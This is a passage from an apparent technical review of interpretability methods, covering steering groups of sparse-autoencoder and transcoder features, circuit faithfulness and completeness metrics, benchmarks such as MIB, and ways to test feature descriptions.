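Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, also use connections to choose features, but they rank a feature higher when more features activate it. To find these connections, they steer each candidate in turn and record the five features whose activations rise most in the candidate's layer and in each later one. This ranking needs only about ten example prompts, and it covers influence through attention, which fixed dot products between transcoder features miss.

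Finally, researchers can group features by hand in an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to a particular output. A group treated as one node is called a supernode. In Hanna and colleagues' library, users inspect the text that activates each feature and the tokens it promotes, then merge features that seem to have the same role. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* replaces this judgement with rules. It measures each feature's activation on specially written prompts, classifies the feature by fixed thresholds, and merges features that get the same label.

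### How hard supernodes are steered

Hanna and colleagues' library has no special operation for a supernode. The user lists the features and gives a layer, a token position and a new activation for each. The user therefore has to choose the strength for each feature separately, unless they apply one rule to the whole list.

Ameisen and colleagues often multiply activations by −1. Applied to every feature in a supernode at one layer of an ordinary transcoder, this adds

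$$-2\sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

to the residual stream. Removing the supernode would add half as much, so an answer that changes under this intervention might survive if the supernode were merely absent. With a cross-layer transcoder, steering even one feature already changes several layers, much as a group intervention does.

A supernode is also specific to one prompt, and its features may all be inactive on neutral text. To get a FADE score for a supernode, an experimenter would therefore have to clamp its features to chosen values and decide which tokens to steer. The score would show whether the supernode can introduce its concept into other text, not whether it mattered for the original answer.

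### Modules for countries and languages

Deng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for steering groups. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital, currency or language of ten countries. To change the country, they turned off the module for the country in the question and turned up the module for another. After this swap, a question about China's language could produce "English", the right answer for Nigeria. They also swapped the modules for the type of fact, and then both kinds together. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the single feature whose removal had changed the model's next-token probabilities most.

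| What they tried to change | Success with modules | Success with single features |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Type of fact | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Groups did better in every case, but single features also succeeded at least three quarters of the time. We wouldn't expect this if redundancy made individual features weak in general. The task makes steering easier, because the prompt already asks for a short fact and steering only has to change which fact the model gives.

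Part of the modules' advantage may come from how they were chosen. Deng and colleagues removed candidate modules and kept those whose removal changed the model's top answers in the most meaningful way, but they chose single features only by the size of the change. The modules had therefore already shown the right kind of effect, while a single feature might have had a large effect of some other kind. However, the steering test used differently worded prompts, so the modules weren't simply fitted to the test questions. A module that spans many layers also pushes the model at each of them, so the total push was probably larger.

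Modules were less reliable on other tasks. Average success at translating English words ranged from 64% to 98%, depending on whether Deng and colleagues changed the word, the language or both. Average success at changing verbs, such as putting them in the past tense, ranged from 19% to 48%.

They also tried the translation task with transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, and their modules succeeded about 27% of the time. This is one of the few results on groups of transcoder features, and it is much lower than the SAE results on the same task. It isn't directly comparable to the average FADE scores, which are far lower, because success here means producing a counterfactual translation. Grouping transcoder features evidently doesn't make up for whatever advantage residual-stream SAEs have in steering. A comparison with single transcoder features on the same translations would show whether grouping helps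 at all.

### When adding features makes steering worse

A larger group can steer worse than one of its members. Zhang and colleagues studied knowledge conflicts, in which the text in a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. They tried to make the model answer from the text on questions where it normally didn't.

Zhang and colleagues started from SPARE, an earlier method that picks SAE features whose activations are associated with answering from the text. On 200 questions, they compared steering all the features that favoured such answers at layer 30 or 31 of Gemma-2-9B with steering each one alone. Most single features had little effect, but some changed more answers than the whole set did. The researchers think many of the selected features were merely active alongside the important ones, and that steering them added noise.

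The study's own selection kept only eight features for one dataset, spread over layers 24 to 28. Together, these eight did better than any one of them alone, although a large group in the same study did worse than some of its individual members.

It is hard to tell whether the small group had a larger effect because it was steered more strongly. Zhang and colleagues steered single features at 2.0 times their largest activation, and the group at 0.9 times. If every decoder direction has length 1, the two features at layer 28 would add vectors of length 121 and 177 when steered alone. The eight features together would add a vector of length 122 if their directions were at right angles, and 313 if they were identical. These totals ignore any change to the signal between layers. The group's combined vector could therefore be shorter than the longer of the two single-feature vectors, or almost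 twice as long.

Another of their experiments suggests that at least some of the features act as copies. Features in neighbouring layers often had decoder directions similar to that of an important layer-28 feature. When Zhang and colleagues added this feature's direction at earlier layers, it worked about as well as at layer 28. So steering the similar features may amount to adding nearly the same vector several times.

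Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18% over the best method that steers many features. Average accuracy across three models and two datasets rose from about 57% to 67%. More than half of the gain came from Gemma-2-9B on one dataset, a combination on which SPARE had done unusually badly.

Liu and colleagues also found that as they raised the number of steered features from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. They then made 32 mixtures by replacing half of the top 100 features with random ones from slightly further down the ranking. Some of these mixtures did better than the original top 100, so the top-ranked features weren't the best group.

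This led to their method of adding close neighbours of the best features. In a test on reducing toxic language with Gemma-2-2B, they included two useful controls:

- Filling the same places with random candidates instead of neighbours gave success rates 2.0 to 6.1 percentage points lower than their method, depending on how they chose the initial features.
- Steering ten times as many features gave rates 1.4 to 3.3 points lower than the standard selection.

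The neighbours themselves added only 1.0 to 1.7 points to the standard selection. The baselines are also uncertain, because one standard selection method scores 68.6% in this comparison and 73.8% in the main results for the same task and model.

Stronger steering probably doesn't explain the neighbours' advantage. Liu and colleagues multiply each neighbour's coefficient by its cosine similarity to the closest initial feature. If an initial feature and its neighbour both start with a coefficient of 1 and have a similarity of 0.5, reducing the neighbour's coefficient this way gives a combined vector of length 1.32. Two unrelated features at full strength give one of length 1.41. The small improvement therefore seems to come from a better steering direction. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, the method helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 2.8 points.

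### Removing fifty induction features

The clearest predictions from redundancy are about what happens when features are removed, and a small experiment from 2026 shows how the effect grows with the size of the group. The experiment tested induction, where a model that has read "A B" and later reads "A" again predicts "B". An independent researcher trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, ranked its features by how much more active they were on 2,000 such sequences than on matched controls, and removed the highest-ranked ones together. Before any features were removed, the model with the SAE in place predicted the right token about 58% of the time.

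| Features removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Average fall per additional feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

The top five features account for only about a quarter of the effect of the top fifty, which supports testing features in groups. When the SAE was retrained from two other random starts, removing the top fifty lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points. The features changed each time, but the pattern of many small contributions seems real.

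It is less clear that the features back one another up. If they did, removing the first few should have little effect, and the losses should grow as fewer backups remain. In the toy model, removing a second feature causes a much larger loss than removing the first. Here, the loss per feature shrank. That could still happen with backups if the strongest features were removed first, or if even fifty features were too few to exhaust the backups. But the curve looks more like the result of many features each contributing a little.

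Removing fifty random features lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, but this control is weak. The SAE had about 16,000 features, of which 100 were active on each token, so a random set of fifty would average only 0.3 active features per token. A fairer control would remove fifty features that are unrelated to copying but about as active as the induction features on the same sequences.

The effect in this experiment also depended heavily on the method of removal. Setting one attention head's output to zero lowered the best induction feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7%. Results for a group of features could be just as sensitive to this choice, and the effects of unusual values might accumulate as more features are set to zero.

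### What a group's success says about its members

Suppose ten features all have the description "rivers". Steering one of them makes the model write about rivers, and steering any of the other nine does nothing. If the nine don't interfere when all ten are steered together, the group scores as well as the one good feature, and someone who sees only the group's score might conclude that all ten descriptions are right.

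This problem arises in practice with Deng and colleagues' modules. Steering between countries worked very well even though none of the feature descriptions in the Spain modules mentioned Spain, so those descriptions were wrong or at least incomplete. The label of a whole group can be wrong too. When Deng and colleagues steered towards the verb "sink" in questions about the past tense, the model sometimes answered "sought" or "slid". They suggest that the module may represent words beginning with "s".

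Researchers also can't predict a group's effect by adding up the descriptions of its features. Someone who read the labels for philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder would have no reason to expect that turning down all three features would fill a soup recipe with meaningless codes.

Leaving out one member at a time is a natural way to find out which ones matter, but redundant features would hide one another's effects. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members, handles this better. It adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages the improvement that each one brings:

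$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[F(P_i \cup \{i\}) - F(P_i)\big]$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in a given order, and the empty set scores zero. The values add up to $F(S)$. Three interchangeable features with a group score of 1 get a third each, and a feature that never changes the score gets zero. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, which would take about 360,000 continuations with FADE's settings. A random sample of orders would take far fewer continuations.

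A high Shapley value only shows that a feature helps produce the shared concept. If the feature's own description is "rivers that form borders", the experimenter still has to check whether it promotes those rivers in particular.

### A fair test of a group

A group's score needs to be compared with random groups that match it in more than size, because a control group that is mostly inactive, or that pushes less, would make almost any chosen group look good. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's unrelated groups are a good example. Before running the test, they set rules for how active the features had to be on ordinary requests, how similar their directions could be, and how large the combined push should be. Only 71 features met the rules for single features, and they drew five groups of three from these.

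The experimenter also has to compare the group with its best member at equal total steering strength. When all the features are at one layer, the experimenter can match the length of the combined vector or the angle by which it turns the residual stream. Features at several layers have no single length to match, so the experimenter could instead match the KL divergence between steered and unsteered next-token probabilities on ordinary text, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for single features. If the group still has a larger effect, its members contribute something that stronger steering along one direction does not.

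Researchers should choose the group before they see its score. Even if no group has a real effect, the best of 100 random groups will score well by chance, just as the best of seven steering factors does. Choosing the group on one set of prompts and scoring it on another avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues chose their features on development questions, then tried the same settings on a third dataset with more elaborate false contexts. On that dataset, the model answered from the text 58–61% of the time with steering and 48–52% of the time without it.

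Side effects need a separate test, preferably one that steers the same tokens as the main experiment. Deng and colleagues found that removing country modules left accuracy on verbs at 100%, but removing verb modules reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%. Zhang and colleagues found larger side effects with SPARE's larger groups. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma-2-9B scored about 69% when they steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered every token, it scored 23%, slightly worse than guessing, and produced fragments of web addresses. With their own smaller groups, the model scored between 60% and 67% under the same conditions.

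## Scoring whole circuits

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also proposed evaluating whole circuits. A circuit is a set of components, often including the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Researchers usually score a circuit by its circuit faithfulness.

### The share of behaviour that remains

Let $m$ be a number that measures the behaviour, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, averaged over many prompts. The experimenter measures it three times: in the full model $M$, with only the circuit $C$ working normally, and with every component ablated, which is the empty circuit $\varnothing$. Circuit faithfulness is

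$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model's logit for "Mediterranean" is 4.0 higher than its logit for "Atlantic". With everything ablated, the gap is still 0.5, perhaps because "Mediterranean" is more common in such sentences. With only the circuit working, the gap is 3.3. The score is then $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8$, so the circuit accounts for 80% of what the prompt contributes to the answer.

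This test uses prompts on which the behaviour already occurs, and the circuit's features keep the activations they have on those prompts. The test needs no steering factor, so the score can't be lowered by choosing one that is too small. But unlike FADE, the test can't measure whether the features would introduce their concept into unrelated text.

### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Suppose components A and B each supply enough information for the right answer. The circuit {A} then scores 1 when everything else is ablated, but removing A from the full model changes nothing because B is still there. To catch this, researchers also measure completeness by ablating the circuit and scoring the rest of the model, which should score 0.

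If A and B are both necessary, the results are different:

| Circuit | Either is enough: circuit kept alone | Either is enough: circuit removed | Both are needed: circuit kept alone | Both are needed: circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping only the circuit shows whether it is sufficient, and removing it shows whether the model can produce the behaviour without it. The circuit {A} passes one of these tests in each case, even though it leaves out B. A score of 0 after removal doesn't prove that a circuit is complete in the ordinary sense, because removing just one necessary component also stops the behaviour.

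Comparing the two tests gives a rough measure of redundancy. If three features are interchangeable, any one of them is enough to keep the behaviour, and the experimenter must remove all three to stop it. If the three features form a chain, all of them are needed to keep the behaviour, and removing any one stops it. If redundancy is as strong as Golimblevskaia and colleagues suppose, small circuits should be sufficient, and the behaviour should survive until the experimenter removes many features.

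*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes two more versions. Both start from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names in it. The experimenter restores the normal activations either inside the circuit, which should bring the right answer back, or everywhere outside it, which should not. Restoring the circuit is an easier test than keeping only the circuit, because later components outside the circuit receive the restored signal and can process it. A circuit may therefore pass even if it leaves out something essential near the output.

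### Circuits made of features

Most early circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) instead built circuits from the features of SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement. Each prompt has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $m$ compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. To decide which features belong in the circuit, they estimate how much $m$ would change if one feature took the value it has on the partner prompt:

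$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,\big(z_i^{\text{partner}} - z_i\big)$$

If a feature's activation goes from 1 to 3 and the derivative is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. In practice, the method averages the derivative over ten points between the two values, which is more accurate in early layers. Features whose average estimate exceeds a threshold in absolute value become nodes in the circuit. A feature counts as a separate node at each token position.

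In the feature circuits, around 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and around 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. With circuits built from neurons, it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for half. These scores cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test prompts used different words from the prompts used to find the circuit.

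Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even though preserving it took hundreds. This is the pattern of a chain, in which every link is needed, and the opposite of what strong redundancy predicts. The method could easily have missed backup features, because it ranks each feature by the effect of changing it alone. But any backups outside the circuit were unable to maintain the model's performance.

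This evidence isn't conclusive for transcoders. Some of these SAEs are on the residual stream, so an experimenter would probably have to remove more transcoder features to get the same result.

Marks and colleagues also wanted circuits small enough for a person to read. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where a clause separates the subject from its verb, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. They could then describe a plausible algorithm in which some features detect whether the subject is plural, others detect where the clause begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. Both circuits scored 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuits that account for most of it are too large to explain in this way.

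### Circuits for a steering effect

A circuit score can also measure the effect of steering. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used this kind of score to study refusal in three chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B). They steered with the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and looked for the connections that carry the effect from the steered layer to the output. The nodes in their circuits are attention and MLP modules, not features.

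They treat the steered run as the full model and the unsteered run as the empty circuit. To score a circuit, they steer the model but hold every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. At each position in the response, $m$ is the logit of the token the steered model would write minus the logit of the token the unsteered model would write. If steering moves this difference from −2 to 3 and the circuit alone moves it to 2.25, the circuit recovers $4.25/5 = 0.85$ of the effect, which is their threshold for a faithful circuit.

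Circuits reached that threshold with about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. Random circuits with twice as many connections scored below 0.10. Removing the circuit instead left almost none of the steering effect, whatever the circuit's size. Even circuits too small to carry the effect alone evidently contained connections that the effect required, so the connections again look more like links in a chain than backups for one another.

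In the same study, vectors from different steering methods pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. But their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another. Two features with dissimilar decoder directions might therefore still depend on the same later components.

This method can't explain why a transcoder feature fails to steer. Cheng and colleagues kept only the prompts on which steering had changed whether the model refused, and skipped positions where the steered and unsteered models would write the same token. For a feature with a FADE score near zero, that could leave very few prompts and positions to measure. Where the two runs hardly differ, $m(M) - m(\varnothing)$ is close to zero, and dividing by it produces noise.

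### One circuit, many scores

The score can fall outside the range 0 to 1, even though the formula looks like a proportion. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of ambiguous sentences inspired by *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M. With only that circuit working, the model's preference was more than three times as strong as normal. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that weaken the preference for the answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. A feature circuit in Gemma scored 0.07, and adding more features brought the score towards 1 slowly and unevenly.

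The score also depends on how the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or features
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- which tokens to ablate
- whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

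They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues' main example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which originally scored 87% when components were replaced with their averages over prompts with three different names. The original researchers had described their circuit as a set of connections, but when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, the median score was well over 100%. Using activations from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered the score, as did ablating every token rather than only the positions outside the circuit's description. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average.

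The order of averaging and dividing matters too. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 4.1, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. A circuit can therefore match the model's average while matching it badly on most prompts. On real prompts, some individual scores were in the tens of thousands of percent because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

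Some of this sensitivity comes from ambiguity about what the circuit is supposed to do. Averages over similar prompts preserve whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that the next word should be a name, so a circuit tested with averages only has to choose between names. Setting components to zero destroys that information, so the circuit also has to work out that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a tiny model with a known algorithm. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so it belongs in the circuit when ablating with zeros but not when substituting values from another input. They conclude that defining the best circuit requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts.

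Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fix these choices so that methods can compete on equal terms. They substitute activations from a matched prompt with a different answer, and they score circuits of many sizes instead of one. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's connections, their two measures are

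$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 only if the circuits match the model at every size. If a method's circuits score 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

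The table gives CMD for circuits made of heads and MLPs. The two middle columns both use edge attribution patching, which estimates every connection's importance from derivatives. They differ only in the kind of ablation used to find the circuit. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) opened the benchmark to outside teams, and the last column gives the lowest score they then reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

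| Task and model | Random circuits | Found with averages | Found with matched prompts | Lowest score, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The benchmark scores circuits on matched prompts, which gives an advantage to circuits that were found with matched prompts. A low score on a task in one model also doesn't guarantee a low score in another. One method scored 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen2.5 0.5B, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits.

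These low distances are also less impressive than they look, because the integral gives little weight to small circuits. If circuits with up to 1% of the connections recovered nothing, and circuits with 2% or more matched the model exactly, CMD would be only about 0.015. In Llama 3.2 3B, 1% of the connections that Cheng and colleagues considered is more than 1,200, already too many to read. CMD can therefore be near-perfect even if every circuit small enough for a person to interpret fails completely.

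### Behaviour that no feature explains

Feature circuits are harder to score because a dictionary never reproduces the model's activations exactly. Marks and colleagues include the reconstruction errors in the circuit as separate nodes, so the features and errors together reproduce the original model. The dictionary's inaccuracy then doesn't lower the circuit's score.

But an error node is a whole vector, and it has no description. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the errors made up 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. The errors can account for a much larger share of the model's behaviour. When they removed the residual-stream errors from their circuits, the score fell sharply, and adding more features could not bring it close to 1. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

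There are at least two explanations. The errors may contain information that the dictionary has no feature for. Or removing the errors may leave the model with activations unlike any it normally produces, so that later layers stop working properly. Only the first would mean the circuit is missing part of the mechanism.

An experimenter can at least show how much a circuit's score depends on the errors by reporting the score with the errors, without them, and for the errors alone. If these scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, adding the features to the errors raises the score by 0.5, but the features alone score only 0.2. A reader who saw only the 0.8 would probably attribute all of it to the features.

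The milder result for MLP errors is encouraging for transcoders, but it comes from SAEs, and a transcoder's errors may contain different things.

### Does the transcoder respond as the MLP does?

When researchers trace a circuit through transcoders, they read its connections from the transcoder's weights. The connections are right only if the real MLP responds to changes in its input in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes with each input. Where a transcoder uses ReLU, its Jacobian on a given token is a sum over the active features:

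$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\,:\,z_i > 0} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

They treated this table and the MLP's own table as two long vectors and computed their cosine similarity. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3.

Nearly all of that agreement came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match a single MLP neuron. Using only these features also gave agreement of about 0.3, while using only the others gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, with no trained dictionary, matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. So for a feature that doesn't match a neuron, the circuit's arrows may describe dependencies that the model doesn't have.

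This comparison may be too harsh. A Jacobian covers small changes in every direction, including many that ordinary text never produces. Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that they didn't test how well the two agree under large changes, such as those made by steering and ablation. Ameisen and colleagues found closer agreement, but they used a different type of transcoder and a different test.

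Earlier research traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and ablating the features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing a group of transcoder features in a single layer can therefore have a large effect, even if steering one of them on random text would do little.

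A circuit can score high even if some arrows in its diagram are wrong. When the experimenter keeps or ablates whole features in the original model, the model determines how a change in one feature affects the others, so the arrows are never used. To test the arrows, the experimenter has to ablate single connections, or change one feature and check whether later features respond as the diagram predicts.

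### A perfect score with every description wrong

The most serious limit for the purpose of Golimblevskaia and colleagues is that none of the terms in the formula, $m(C)$, $m(M)$ and $m(\varnothing)$, depends on the feature descriptions. Suppose a circuit of 60 features scores 1 on questions about which sea a river flows into. It would still score 1 if someone changed the description "names of rivers" to "types of cheese" and replaced the other 59 descriptions with equally wrong ones.

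A high circuit score would show that the features together matter for some behaviour, but it would not reduce the doubts about their descriptions.

A test of both would have to use the descriptions to predict the results of interventions on the circuit. A person or a language model could read the descriptions and connections, without seeing the model's answers, and predict what happens when an experimenter removes some features or swaps them for others. The experimenter would then carry out the interventions in the original model. As a control, someone else would make predictions after the descriptions had been shuffled among the features. If $p$ is the share of correct predictions with the real descriptions and $q$ the share with shuffled ones, a simple score would be

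$$\frac{p - q}{1 - q}$$

If the two accuracies are 70% and 40%, the score is 0.5. Wrong descriptions would score about 0, no matter how faithful the circuit was. The formula is only a suggestion, but several existing experiments include parts of such a test.

One part of *MIB* requires researchers to state an algorithm and predict from it. They might claim, for example, that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and that certain features represent the carry. The experimenter gives the model 17 + 25 but sets those features to their values on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With the best layer and method that Mueller and colleagues tried, such predictions were correct 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2-2B. On easy science questions, the average across layers in Gemma was 88% for directions trained specifically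 to represent the answer, 82% for selected entries of the raw activation vector, and 70% for selected SAE features. However, these predictions come from an algorithm that a researcher proposed, not from descriptions of individual features.

Marks and colleagues did use descriptions. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender always predicted the profession. A person then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed to be about gender. In the 2024 version, accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's output became almost useless for guessing gender. The person's judgements were evidently good enough overall, but a few wrong ones could have gone unnoticed because the result depends on all the removals together.

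### Comparing with supervised features

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, come closest to testing descriptions and interventions together. They use indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where three attributes of a prompt determine the computation: the name of the recipient, the name of the giver, and which name comes first. Because they know the attributes, they can build features for them directly. The feature for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on prompts with that recipient minus the average on all prompts:

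$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

To change the recipient from John to Mary, they add $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ to the activation. The edit counts as correct if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the activation from a real prompt in which the recipient is Mary. They edit whole groups of attention heads with the same role because editing a single head has a weaker effect.

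These supervised features show what a good dictionary could achieve at the same place in the model. For SAEs, Makelov and colleagues make the equivalent edit by removing one active feature and adding another, and they choose the pair in two ways:

1. They ignore what the features mean and search for the pair that brings the activation closest to its target.
2. They choose the features whose activity best matches the attributes, such as one that is active when the recipient is John and one that is active when it is Mary.

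The second method measures the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's active prompts that have the attribute with the share of prompts with the attribute on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on 50 prompts, 40 of which have Mary as the recipient, and Mary is the recipient in 80 prompts overall, the shares are 0.8 (40/50) and 0.5 (40/80), and the F1 score is 0.62.

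Comparing the accuracy of the two methods helps locate the cause of a failure. If edits work when the experimenter ignores the interpretations but fail when the experimenter relies on them, the dictionary has useful features but the interpretations don't identify them. If both methods fail while the supervised features succeed, the problem is in the dictionary.

SAEs of the standard design did much worse than the supervised features, while two newer designs were competitive, especially when features were chosen without regard to their interpretations. When Makelov and colleagues trained standard SAEs on prompts from the task and replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the model still performed well. The reconstructions contained the necessary information, but changing one or two features was a poor way to control it.

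The better results came from SAEs trained only on prompts from this task. SAEs trained on general web text, which are more like the ones researchers normally use, did even worse. The interpretations were also much simpler than ordinary descriptions, since each was a set of prompts defined by a few known attributes. Makelov and colleagues say identifying suitable attributes takes work for every new task, and their method is hardest to apply to open-ended text.

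This approach could reveal something about transcoders even without attributes for every feature. An experimenter could take questions about a few rivers, average one MLP's output for each river, and use the differences between these averages to edit that output. If these edits changed the model's answer but edits with the transcoder's river features did not, the problem would be in the transcoder or its feature descriptions. If neither changed the answer, that MLP probably has too little influence on it for edits to any feature there to work well.
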